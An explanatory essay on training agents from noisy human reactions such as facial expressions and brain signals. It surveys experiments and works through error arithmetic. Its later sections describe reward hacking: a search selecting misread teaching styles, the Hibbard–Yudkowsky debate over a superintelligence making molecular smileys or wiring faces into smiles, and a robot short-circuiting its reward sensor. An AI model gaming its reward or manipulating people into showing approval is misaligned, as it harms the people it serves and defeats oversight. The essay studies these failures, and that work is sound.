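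Rad and colleagues argue that as long as the multiplier is positive, errors affect how fast a model learns but not how good it eventually becomes. Their results are consistent with this, but they stopped training after 1,410 steps, when the models with faulty rewards were still behind.

They also predict that training time grows in proportion to 1 divided by the multiplier, rather than 1 divided by its square. Their calculation follows a learner's average path and leaves out chance variation between samples. That variation matters for a tutoring robot that gets feedback from a few children a day, so the squared figure is the safer guide.

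### When one explanation draws polite smiles

So far the error rates have been the same for every action. Suppose instead that they differ between two ways the robot can teach common denominators. Explanation A is a plain demonstration, which children like 70 per cent of the time. Explanation B is a story with jokes, which they like 60 per cent of the time. For A, e+ and e− are both 0.2. For B, e+ is 0.1, but e− is 0.4 because children smile politely at the jokes even when the story has confused them.

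The share of reactions that the robot reads as approval is

A: (0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.62

B: (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.70

The robot concludes that children prefer the story, and more data make it more certain. After 100 reactions to each explanation, A still comes out ahead by luck about 10 per cent of the time. After 1,000, that happens less than once in 10,000 trials.

The usual checks on a recogniser would not reveal the problem. The overall error rate is 20 per cent for A and 22 per cent for B, and both multipliers are well above zero. An engineer who tested the software on a mixture of the two lessons would find it about 79 per cent accurate and might expect it to learn slowly but correctly.

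Statisticians have studied this kind of error in *bandit problems*, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options without knowing their average rewards. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (2017) describes a version in which each option has its own function linking its true average reward to the average the learner observes. One application is a survey technique that randomises answers to sensitive questions at a set rate to protect people's privacy. *Local Differential Privacy for Sequential Decision Making in a Changing Environment* (2023) extends the 2017 paper's method to functions that change over time.

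In both cases the learner knows the functions, so it can calculate the true 0.60 from an observed 0.70. It is reasonable to assume this knowledge when someone has chosen the rate of false answers in advance. But a robot's designers would have to measure how often its jokes draw polite smiles, and that rate may differ between classrooms.

Wang and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that error rates do not depend on the situation. They acknowledge that some assumption of this kind is necessary, citing a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that if there are no limits on how rewards can be wrong, every agent can be misled.

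### A reward for going on too long

The constant in the formula, e− − e+, does no harm when a system chooses between two actions that each earn one reward and have the same error rates, because it raises or lowers both rewards equally. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, explains that some methods of training language models remove the constant by subtracting the average reward for several answers to the same question from each answer's reward.

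It does matter when the system controls how many rewards it collects. Suppose the robot can end the lesson or continue for another turn, and that it misreads every turn with an e+ of 0.1 and an e− of 0.4. The child has had enough, and her true reactions average −0.3, which means that she dislikes 65 per cent of the turns. For each extra turn, the robot receives on average

0.5 × (−0.3) + 0.3 = +0.15

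If ending the lesson earns no reward, continuing scores higher. Ten more turns give the robot a total reward of +1.5, while the child's true reactions add up to −3. With these error rates, ending the lesson scores higher only if she dislikes more than 80 per cent of the turns. More data only make the robot's estimate of +0.15 per turn more precise.

Swapping the two error rates produces the opposite fault. Suppose the robot misreads 40 per cent of approvals as disapprovals, and only 10 per cent of disapprovals as approvals. A child whose reactions average +0.3 then gives it an average reward of −0.15 a turn, and it learns to cut short a lesson she is enjoying.

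A TAMER-style agent, which looks only at the next reaction, has the same problem. If it predicts +0.15 for another turn and 0 for stopping, it will choose another turn every time. Subtracting an average across several conversations doesn't fix this, because longer conversations include the constant more times.

### Missing reactions and misplaced credit

A reaction that the system never sees is usually less harmful than one it reads as its opposite. If a child shows only a random half of her reactions and the robot ignores the gaps, as TAMER does, the robot needs about twice as many lessons. If the robot sees all of her reactions but reads a random half of them with the wrong sign, it learns nothing.

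But missing reactions are rarely random. Suppose a child likes half of the explanations and dislikes the other half, but shows 80 per cent of her approval and only 20 per cent of her disapproval. Four-fifths of her visible reactions will then be positive. Even if the robot reads all of them correctly, it will receive an average reward of +0.6 when the true average is 0. This problem may be common, since many users of the recipe robot noticed mistakes without showing it.

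Missing feedback also does lasting damage if it is always missing for the same actions in the same situations. Najar and colleagues ran simulations in which the teacher never commented on about 10 per cent of the combinations of situation and action. In the sorting task, 784 of 1,000 sessions failed to reach the best solution, even though the robot had learned the same task with 10 per cent of judgements wrong. Random mistakes average out as the robot repeats an action, but repetition cannot supply feedback that the teacher never gives. In this case, adding a correct reward from the task cut the failures to 58.

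A lack of reaction can carry information. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* describes a method by James MacGlashan and colleagues that assumes trainers praise a correct action less as the agent becomes more likely to choose it. If so, a blank face late in training can mean that training is going as expected. A robot that treated it as declining approval might abandon a correct action.

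The system can also read a reaction correctly but credit it to the wrong action. If this happens at random to a share c of reactions, the average reward for an action becomes

(1 − c) × (its own average) + c × (the average for other actions)

If half of the reactions are to something other than the AI's action, the average difference in reward between good and bad actions is halved, because those reactions carry no information about the action. Mistaking positive reactions for negative ones and vice versa at the same rate would remove the difference entirely, because each reversed reaction cancels out a correct one.

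Credit that regularly goes to the same wrong action is more dangerous. If the coffee robot blamed every groan at a dropped capsule on its latest movement, closing the lid, that action would in effect have a very high e+. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* notes that its simulated agents' results depended on both the number and timing of correct readings.

### When an error rate is not enough

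The formula gives the right average for any set of readings with known error rates, but the estimates of how much data a system needs also depend on each misreading being independent of the others. If a boy always frowns when he concentrates, the robot will misread him the same way every time and learn no more from his hundredth frown than from his first. Frowns from other children may reduce the effect of this error on a policy for the whole class, but a policy tailored to him would be based on it.

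Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object to experiments that reverse language models' rewards at random, because real labelling mistakes belong to particular questions. They checked 600 examples of questions that people had translated into database queries and found mistakes in 372. Models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12 per cent less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

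The 50 per cent threshold also does not apply to every kind of error. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when up to 70 per cent of the answers used for checking were wrong. This is consistent with the formula, because a wrong answer key does not reverse every reward. If the key gives 12 when the answer is 15, a model that answers 9 still gets no reward, as it should. Correct answers to different questions also share a method, which wrong answers may not, so a model could still learn that method from a minority of questions with correct keys.

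In other cases learning fails well before the threshold. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which one model did almost as well with 40 per cent of rewards reversed as with none, scoring 72 per cent on a mathematics test instead of 76. Another model collapsed at 30 per cent, where the formula predicts only slower learning. The outcome evidently also depends on the training method and the model's existing abilities, which an error rate doesn't measure.

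Error rates can change during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker caught 68 per cent of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a stronger one, whose mistakes were presumably harder to spot. A tutoring robot might have the same problem as its explanations improve and its remaining faults draw fainter reactions. The policy may also learn to trigger the errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that such errors can ruin training even if they are rare at first.

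Some errors do less harm than their frequency suggests. Researchers who simulate human feedback have often reversed a fixed 10 per cent of judgements, however obvious the right answer. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates mistakes that fall mainly on pairs of options similar in quality, where choosing the worse one does little harm. Errors in reading faces may follow a similar pattern, since a delighted child is easier to read than a mildly pleased one. A robot could then misread many reactions and still avoid its worst explanations.

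A reward of +1 or −1 also discards the difference between delight and mild approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025), a person gives one score, on a scale with several levels, at the end of each attempt at a task. The robot would then get one score per lesson and would not need to match each frown to an explanation. But if the lesson contained 20 explanations, the robot would need many lessons to work out which of them had earned the score.

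## What happened when agents were trained on people's reactions?

In theory, an agent can learn from faces even if it misreads a third of them, provided that it sees enough faces and misreads them equally often whichever action it took. Researchers have been training machines on human reactions since at least 2007. Most of their experiments made the problem easier by having people pull faces on purpose, giving the agent a correct reward from the task as well, or training on recordings. A tutoring robot that learned from a child's frowns might have none of these advantages.

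### Early experiments with faces and laughter

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, by Guangliang Li and three colleagues, describes several early systems. In 2007, Joost Broekens found that a robot learned significantly faster when it also received feedback from a person's facial expressions. The person wore nine stickers on their face to help the system recognise expressions. Broekens gave each expression a fixed value and added it to the reward from the task, so the robot still received correct information from the task when the software misread a face.

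In 2016, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton tested a method called face valuing on an agent that had to select a grip. The user gave negative feedback by hand, and the agent learned to predict future reward from the user's face. In effect, it learned which expressions tended to come before a complaint. It adapted quickly when the user's preferences changed, and the user had to give less explicit feedback. But the test had only one user, who was well trained. Cui and colleagues also point out that the agent based its choices on the face alone, without considering the state of the task.

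Gordon and colleagues (2016) ran the experiment closest to the fractions lesson. Their robot helped 34 preschool children learn a second language over two months. Software estimated each child's valence and engagement from the face, and the robot used a weighted sum of the two as its reward. The robot came to use different motivational strategies with different children. This shows that the rewards changed its behaviour, but not that the estimates were accurate, since random rewards would also have led it to treat the children differently.

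Leite and colleagues built a chess companion for children that chose among several empathic responses. Its reward was the change in the child's valence from before the response to after it. Subtracting the earlier reading removes some of the effect of the child's general mood, so a cheerful child does not make every response look good. Unrelated events that happen at the same time as the response, such as a chair scraping, can still affect the reward.

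Two other teams used an audience's laughs and smiles to shape a robot's humour. Laughter is an unusually suitable reward for a comedian because making people laugh is most of the job. It is less suitable for a tutor, since a child can laugh throughout a fractions lesson without learning anything.

### A car that took happiness as praise

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) trained a small robot car to find its way through a physical maze while a camera recorded a person's face. Software sorted the person's expressions into eight categories. The car received +1 for "happy" and −1 for anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness.

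The car kept two separate estimates for each action. One, Q, predicted the total future reward from the maze, and the other, H, predicted the person's feedback, as in TAMER. It usually took the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

Both weights started at 1, but α_h shrank by 0.01 per cent at every step, so it halved after about 6,900 steps. The person's reactions guided early exploration, and the maze's own reward gradually took over.

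The software gave the wrong sign for about 15 per cent of expressions, and the car still learned, as expected from the error arithmetic. But the demonstration is weak evidence that the car learned from facial expressions, because it also had a reward for reaching the goal, which can be enough to teach an agent a small maze. The expressions could only have made learning faster, and Arakawa and colleagues showed the learning process in a video, without a learning curve or a comparison run with the camera off.

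The careful comparisons were done in simulation, where a program played the observer. In an 8-by-8 maze, the program gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. Adding this feedback to the maze's reward helped the agent when the feedback arrived immediately. When it arrived up to two steps late and the agent did not account for the delay, the agent did about as well as one with no feedback.

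In other runs, the feedback stopped after 30 attempts, as if the observer had left. An agent that relied only on the observer then stopped improving, while the combined method kept learning from the maze. The observer was simulated and had no facial expressions to misread, so these runs tested late and missing feedback but not feedback with its sign reversed.

### Museum visitors and a Mario agent

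Li and colleagues ran a much larger study at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained agents to play a version of Super Mario. Up to four relatives or friends at a time each trained their own agent in the same room for 15 minutes. They pressed one key for good moves and another for bad ones, while a camera filmed their faces.

The researchers told about half of the visitors that their agent would learn from their facial expressions as well as the keys. In fact, every agent learned only from the keys, because reading faces in real time was too difficult in a busy museum. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard with the scores of the others in their group.

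After discarding the data of 63 people, Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from a person's face which key they had pressed. For each of about 207,000 key presses, the network received two seconds of video centered on the press. The researchers tested it only on people whose faces were not in the training data.

| Condition | People | Positive presses identified | Negative presses identified | Overall accuracy | Signal left |
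|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 109 | 62% | 69% | 66% | 31% |
| Told to use their faces | 100 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 38% |
| Leaderboard | 135 | 75% | 70% | 73% | 45% |
| Both | 154 | 79% | 75% | 78% | 54% |

The last column is the multiplier 1 − e+ − e−, calculated from the two columns of identified presses. The visitors in the first row behaved most like ordinary users, and their faces were the hardest to read.

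A leaderboard raised accuracy more than an instruction to use facial expressions did. People who had been told to use their faces mainly moved their mouths more, while those with a leaderboard moved almost the whole face more. Competition probably made them care more about the result, but it may also have given them something else to react to. A girl might smile and press the positive key because her agent has just overtaken her brother's. The network would then predict the key correctly, even though neither the smile nor the keypress was a reaction to Mario's last jump.

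To test whether an agent could learn from the network's guesses, Li and colleagues substituted them for the key presses in the recorded sessions and trained new agents on the altered records. They trained other agents on random signs, the correct signs, and the original key presses. After every 200 steps, they tested each agent on 20 games.

In the first three conditions, the agents trained on faces did only a little better than those trained on random signs. In the fourth, the agents trained on faces reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for those trained on the correct signs. Completing a level earns 100 points, so neither group can have completed one often. One of the researchers had earlier trained an agent with the keys to score 120 points on the easiest level within 12 attempts.

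Even agents given the correct sign (plus or minus) for each piece of feedback improved quickly and then got worse, so misreading was only part of the problem. Many visitors first taught Mario to run to the right, which wins most of the points, and then tried to teach tricks that win none, such as picking up mushrooms. Agents trained on the original key presses recovered from this, but those trained on signs alone did not, apparently because a sign doesn't record how strong the feedback was, as several quick presses in a row do. Li and colleagues suggest predicting the strength of a reaction as well as its sign.

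The network also had help in the test that a real system would not have, because each key press marked a moment when the person was making a judgement. A tutoring robot would have to find those moments itself, which the face-reading software in the recipe experiment failed to do reliably. People pressed keys much less often as the sessions went on, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether facial expressions are useful once a person has stopped pressing keys.

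No agent in the study learned live from a face. In the replay, each agent learned from moves that a different agent had made under correct feedback. In a live session, a misread groan would change what Mario did next, and the trainer would react to that. She might groan again until the agent read her correctly, or laugh at how badly it was playing, and a recording cannot show which is more common.

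### Learning from people who were not teaching

Cui and colleagues wanted reactions that people had not intended as lessons. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi and gave them a financial stake in how it drove. Each person started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 a session to lease the taxi. They earned $6 for each passenger it picked up, and lost $1 when it hit a roadblock and $5 when it hit a parked car. At the end they exchanged their chips for a gift card. The researchers made the taxi drive badly, often sending it toward roadblocks or parked cars as if they were passengers.

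The payments meant that the researchers knew how much each event was worth to the viewer. They did not have to decide in advance that a smile was good. Instead, they trained a network to work out the value of an event from the reaction to it, and then used the network to teach a new taxi:

1. Standard software measures action units and head position in each frame of video. A further calculation picks out the rhythm of nods and shakes.
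2. The network takes these measurements over a short period around an event and estimates the probability that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5. It does not see the game.
3. The new taxi starts with no idea which object is worth which amount. There are six ways to assign three values to three objects, and it considers them equally likely.
4. After each event, it multiplies the probability of each assignment by the probability the network gave to the value in that assignment, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
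5. It plans a route that would be nearly the best possible if the most probable assignment were true.

Steps 3 and 4 allow the taxi to learn from very weak evidence. Suppose that after each passenger the network gives +6 a probability of 40 per cent and the other two values 30 per cent each. One such reading makes little difference, but after ten, each of the two assignments that give passengers the highest value, +6, is (0.4/0.3)^10, or about 18, times as probable as each of the others. The combined probability of those two assignments rises from 33 to 90 per cent. This assumes that the network's errors are independent, which they would not be if, for example, one viewer always smiled when something bad happened.

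Two of the researchers labelled the viewers' gestures in the recordings without seeing the game. Frowning eyebrows tended to follow bad events, and nods good ones. Smiles were common but had no strong link with either, so a rule that counted "happy" as +1, like the robot car's, would have worked poorly here. Reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 also looked very similar.

#### How well could people do it?

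Before relying on the network, the six researchers tried the task themselves. Each watched a recording from every viewer next to a version of the game that showed coloured shapes instead of the objects, then ranked the three objects by value. Cui and colleagues scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guessing.

The average score was 0.21, meaning that the researchers put about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This was not statistically significant. Individual averages ranged from −0.18 to 0.57, and only the best was clearly better than guessing. Cui and colleagues conclude that the reactions contain enough information to rank the objects but that people differ in their ability to use it. That conclusion is fair, because the best score remained significant after correcting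 for the fact that six people were tested. But most of the researchers learned little from the faces, even though they knew exactly what they were looking for.

The network did significantly better than guessing on new recordings of the same 17 viewers. It mostly did well on the viewers the researchers had found easy to read and badly on those they had found hard to read, which suggests that some people showed their reactions more than others.

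The network could recognise what had happened, but not whether the taxi had made a good decision. Cui and colleagues also trained versions to predict whether each action was the best one available, or how much better it was than the taxi's usual choice. On new data, none of these did better than always guessing the same value. They suspect that timing was the problem, because two moments a fraction of a second apart can look almost identical on a face but need different labels. This failure matters more for a tutor than for a taxi, because a teacher's mistakes are often poor decisions whose effects appear later.

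#### The live test

Ten new people then each watched one session in which the taxi learned from their faces as it drove. In nine sessions it earned more than a taxi driving at random would be expected to, and in eight the difference was statistically significant. At the end of seven of the sessions, the most probable assignment was one that gave passengers the highest value, but the taxi's confidence in this was high in only three.

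Random driving is an easy standard to beat because the learning taxi also had a route planner. A fairer comparison is with a taxi that plans well but picks one of the six assignments at random. It would give passengers the highest value a third of the time, or in about three sessions out of ten. It would do so in seven or more of the ten sessions only about 2 per cent of the time, so the faces probably helped.

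Because the pandemic prevented laboratory sessions, Cui and colleagues tested friends at home, without payment and without the practice session that the original viewers had. The researchers expect that these conditions made the results worse, because the friends had less reason to care and understood the game less well. However, friends may also have been more expressive than strangers, which would have improved the results.

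#### From taxis to cans

Cui and colleagues also used the network on a different task, in which fourteen of the original viewers watched a real robot arm sort objects. The viewers earned $2 when the arm recycled a can and lost $1 when it recycled anything else. Each person saw seven of eight fixed sequences of movements. The researchers adapted the network to produce a single score for how positive a face looked, then averaged the score over each sequence and over all the viewers.

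The resulting ranking of the eight sequences correlated with the ranking by money earned (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). This is an encouraging sign that a network trained on reactions to one machine can interpret reactions to another. But the network had been trained on the same people, and the score for each sequence pooled many people's reactions. The arm also did not learn from the reactions. It repeated movements that the researchers had programmed, and the faces were used only to rank those movements afterwards.

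### Language models that learn from reactions

More recent systems have applied parts of this idea to language models. *Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) describes a model that changes its style mid-answer in response to the user's facial expression. Software estimates from webcam video whether the user is engaged, confused, frustrated or bored. If signs of confusion last long enough, the model may switch at the end of a sentence to simpler language or a concrete example.

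In a study with 20 people, the system took 21 per cent less time than ordinary chatbots. Participants also reported a larger gain in understanding with it than with the same language model without the camera. The gain was the rise in their self-rating divided by the largest rise possible, so moving from 3 to 5 on a seven-point scale counted as 0.5.

The system used facial expressions as an input, not as a reward. It learned its rules for choosing a style through reinforcement learning on about 25,000 conversations generated by GPT-4o, and the 20 participants' expressions did not change those rules. The study also had no version that switched styles at random times, so some of the benefit may have come from the examples and simpler wording, whether or not the system had read the user's face correctly.

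Other researchers do train language models on real people's reactions, but on written ones. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who complains, "I said YES or NO only." The model calculates the probability of each word in its earlier answer twice, with and without the complaint in view. The training signal for a word is

log(probability with the complaint) − log(probability without it)

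If the complaint lowers a word's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the signal is about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely in similar conversations. The user never gave a rating, but a complaint in words contains much more information than a frown, including what was wrong and which answer was at fault.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also trains models on users' conversations, including their natural-language feedback and long-term history, and reports clear improvements for individual users. The training used a fixed set of past conversations, so the models did not keep learning as people reacted to their new answers.

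Training on simulated users avoids the difficulty of reading emotions. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025), a program plays the user and produces both the next remark and an emotion. The dialogue model receives +1 if the emotion is positive, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it is negative, and its training compares several possible replies to the same remark. *RLVER* (2025) also uses a simulated user's emotion scores to train a model to be empathetic, and reports that the model matched leading commercial systems on a test of empathy. In both cases the program outputs the emotion directly, so there is no face to misread. But the model learns to please the simulator, and the reward is wrong wherever the simulator reacts differently from real people.

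Some training for voice systems uses emotion but not listeners' reactions. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) rewards a model when the emotion in its speech resembles the emotion in a recording of a person giving the reply, so a reply can earn the reward even if it annoys the listener. About 22,000 of the paper's 166,000 training comparisons used this criterion.

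### Robots trained on brain signals

Janssens and colleagues found that people often notice a robot's mistakes without showing it. Brain recordings might reveal some of these hidden judgements. They could also help people who cannot easily speak or move their faces.

When a person notices an error, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response called an *error-related potential*. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used this response to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past several obstacles. A network estimated the probability p that a recording contained the response, and the arm's reward combined 1 − p with a reward from the task.

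Towards the end of training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts. An arm rewarded only for success and penalised for collisions never succeeded, while one with a detailed, hand-designed reward succeeded in 54 per cent. Kim and colleagues describe the brain-trained arm as comparable to the one with the detailed reward. Results varied so much between runs that the gap between these two arms may not be reliable, but that variation also makes the results weak evidence that the arms perform equally well.

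The recordings came from 12 people who had watched a different robot make mistakes. They never saw the simulated arm, so the recordings cannot reflect what they thought of its movements. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from a signal as noisy as a real brain recording, as long as each movement is paired with the right kind of recording. It does not test whether a person watching the arm would produce the right signal at the right moment.

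A second line of work uses a headband that shines infrared light into the forehead to measure changes in blood flow. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot arm and two computer games. Their software had an average F1 score of 67 per cent when distinguishing good performance from bad, and 46 per cent when distinguishing three levels of performance. Adding a small amount of data from the person being tested improved both scores. The blood-flow signal lags by five to seven seconds, so it suits long stretches of good or bad performance better than single actions.

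Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, then used recordings from 21 people to train a simulated arm to pick up and place a cube. They compared several ways of using the signal, all based on the formula

new value = β(x + cμ)

Here x is the original quantity, c is the software's confidence in its label ("optimal" or "not optimal"), μ is a typical value for actions with that label, and β is a scaling factor. In one version x was the reward for a single step, and in another it was the Q-value, the agent's estimate of the total future reward from an action.

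Adding the signal to the reward made little or no difference. Adding it to the Q-value made the arm learn faster, probably because the Q-value more directly affects which action the arm chooses. A third version, which used the signal to decide which past experiences the arm trained on most, helped modestly. The signal was most useful at the start of training and made no difference once the arm was succeeding in more than about a fifth of its attempts.

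The lack of effect on the reward seems to conflict with Kim's result, but Kim's arm could not learn at all from its basic task reward. Santaniello's arm used a method that already worked well on this task, so a slightly better reward had less to add.

Santaniello and colleagues also reversed some of the software's labels at random. The advantage shrank as they reversed more labels, which is good evidence that it came from the information in the labels. But the labels recorded how good the robot's action was according to near-optimal policies, not what the participants thought of it. If a participant preferred a slower, safer movement, the software would learn to treat her approval as a sign of a bad action. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest collecting people's own judgements in future.

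In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to look at computer-generated images and press a button to say whether they were satisfied. The best software predicted the answer with 81 per cent accuracy from two seconds of brain activity just before the press. Zhang and colleagues then built a system that rewrites the prompt and tries again when it detects dissatisfaction. Participants were more satisfied on average with this system than with the ordinary generator, but it does not learn anything for the next user.

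That accuracy comes from favourable conditions. The researchers excluded images that a participant rated differently the second time, which removed the cases where people were unsure. As in the Mario study, the button press also marked where the software should look.

### Comparing the designs

An agent that improves during an experiment may have learned from people's reactions or from something else. The experiments differ in how well they distinguish between these possibilities.

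| Experiment | Did people intend to teach? | Reward from the task as well? | Live learning? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arakawa and colleagues, robot car | Yes | Yes | Yes | None for the car |
| Li and colleagues, Mario | Yes, with keys and sometimes faces | No | No | Random signs and correct signs |
| Cui and colleagues, taxi | No | No | Yes | Random driving |
| Cui and colleagues, cans | No | No | No learning | Random ranking |
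| Kim and colleagues, robot arm | No | Yes | No | The same task without brain signals |
| Santaniello and colleagues (2026), robot arm | No | Yes | No | No brain signals, and labels reversed at random |

The taxi was the only agent that learned live, without a reward from the task, from people the researchers had not asked to teach it. This makes it the best evidence that spontaneous reactions can train an agent. Its test was also the smallest and least formal, but researchers could repeat it cheaply with paid strangers. A stronger version would add a taxi that received another viewer's facial reactions, so that only the connection between the face and the driving differed.

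The taxi succeeded with faces that most of the researchers could hardly read, while the Mario agents learned little from faces that software read with 66 to 73 per cent accuracy. This is most likely because the taxi had much less to learn. It already had a map and could plan a route, so it only had to choose among six explanations of what its owner wanted, and every reaction in the session helped it make that choice. The Mario agents had to learn how to move in many different situations, with only a few reactions to each. A tutoring robot could use the taxi's approach if its designers gave it a short list of teaching styles and it only had to find the one that suited the child. It would need far more reactions to learn how to teach fractions from the child's face.

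## What happens when a system is optimised to produce signs of approval?

The agents that learned from faces had few reactions to learn from and little freedom in what they could do. A system with plenty of both tries many behaviours and keeps those that score well. Some score well only because the system misreads people's reactions to them, so misreadings that are rare among all the behaviours it tries can be common among those it keeps.

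### How a search finds the misread cases

Suppose a tutoring robot can generate endless styles of teaching common denominators, and children's true approval of these styles is spread evenly between 30 and 80 per cent. The software reads every reaction correctly for 99 styles in 100. The remaining style draws polite smiles, perhaps because the robot tilts its head and waits for one, and the software records 95 per cent approval whatever the children think. The robot tries some styles, scores each on enough children to rule out luck, and keeps the one with the highest score.

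| Styles tried | Chance of keeping a misread style | Average recorded approval | Average true approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 10% | 77% | 73% |
| 100 | 63% | 89% | 64% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 55% |

Trying ten styles instead of one helps the children a great deal, but trying 1,000 leaves them no better off than a style picked at random. Recorded approval rises steadily as more styles are tried, so anyone tracking only approval would miss the decline.

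A test beforehand would again miss the problem, because the software misreads only about four in 1,000 reactions to randomly chosen styles. For the misread styles that the robot ends up keeping, the software misreads 40 per cent of reactions on average. An error rate holds only for the mix of behaviours on which it was measured, and training changes that mix.

### Happiness as a machine's basic value

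Researchers were arguing about where such a search might lead before they had trained any agents on faces. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed an alternative to written laws for robots, because he thought such laws would always be ambiguous. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build that recognition permanently into much more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced the machines' behaviour. Hibbard himself warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number, because a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people.

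In a 2006 draft chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a recogniser trained on smiles would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a superintelligence built around it might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), an email to several discussion lists, Hibbard answered that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognise expressions more accurately than a person. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he also called the scenario contradictory because it needed an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

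Yudkowsky (2006), replying by email, agreed that a superintelligence could tell human smiles from molecular smileys, but it would still have to decide which of them counted as smiles. Suppose the training examples are pictures of smiling people, labelled positive, and of dogs, cats and boats, labelled negative. The rules "smiling human faces" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all the labels, because the examples include no molecular smileys. Which rule the AI learns depends on how it generalises, and more computing power won't make it generalise as its designers would.

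In an earlier email, Yudkowsky (2006) explained why nobody would correct the mistake in time. While the AI is weak, it cannot make molecular smileys, so no trainer labels one as wrong. Once it can make them, the vast number of tiny smiles far outweighs the trainers' frowns.

By then, a 2004 paper by Hibbard had replaced the permanent recogniser with one that kept learning. People's agreement would reinforce the system's idea of happiness, and happiness defined in this way would reinforce the system's other behaviour. Yudkowsky thought the new design would fail in the same way, producing molecular loudspeakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" instead of smileys. Hibbard (2006) replied that people agree almost unanimously about what counts as a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent system rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do.

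Hibbard was probably right that a machine that could rearrange the galaxy would know that people did not want it covered in smileys. But it might not act on that knowledge. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, made this point to him in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). If a fixed recogniser calculates the reward, the rest of the system can predict that people would object to a behaviour and still get more reward by choosing it.

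Yudkowsky's argument about training examples is weaker than it looks, because it shows that correct labels can't guarantee the intended rule but not how likely a system is to learn a bad one. Countless rules fit any set of examples, including those from which a toddler learns the word "smile", yet toddlers usually learn the right rule. Optimisation makes the lack of a guarantee more worrying, though, because even if a recogniser generalises correctly in nearly every case, a search for high scores will favour the exceptions.

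His point about timing depends on how powerful the system is. A tutoring robot can't fill a galaxy with smiles to outweigh a child's frowns, so people can keep correcting it as long as they notice that something is wrong.

The objection also applies without smileys. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagined a recogniser that labelled every human expression exactly as Hibbard would. A weak AI would seem to work well because it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard eventually accepted a version of this objection, acknowledging in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that his original proposal might cause AI to alter humans so that they expressed more happiness.

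### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, expressed this kind of failure mathematically. In their model each state s has a true reward r between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

observed reward = C_s(r)

where C_s is a *corruption function* that can differ from state to state. In most states it leaves the reward unchanged. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so there the function turns every reward into 1. Unlike random noise, this error never averages out.

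Their proof that no agent can cope with every possible kind of corruption, which Wang and colleagues cited, pairs any world with a mirror image. In the mirror image, each true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption functions change so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, just as a robot that sees only smiles can't rule out that all of them are merely polite, so it must behave identically in both. At every step its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. Every agent's worst-case shortfall from the best policy is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

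Designers therefore have to assume something about the errors. Assuming that few states are corrupt is natural, but it isn't enough to protect an agent that simply pursues the highest reward it observes. Everitt and colleagues simulated a grid of 25 tiles in which one corrupt tile gave an observed reward of 1 but was worth 0, while one, two or four other tiles were worth 0.9. After a million steps, an agent using Q-learning, a standard method, observed an average reward of about 0.92, but its true average reward was between 0.01 and 0.03.

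They also analysed an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. This is close to what Hibbard expected of an intelligent machine, but it can fail just as badly, because the agent may have no way to find out which states are corrupt. It does better if it can learn about one state from a different one. For instance, the household robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

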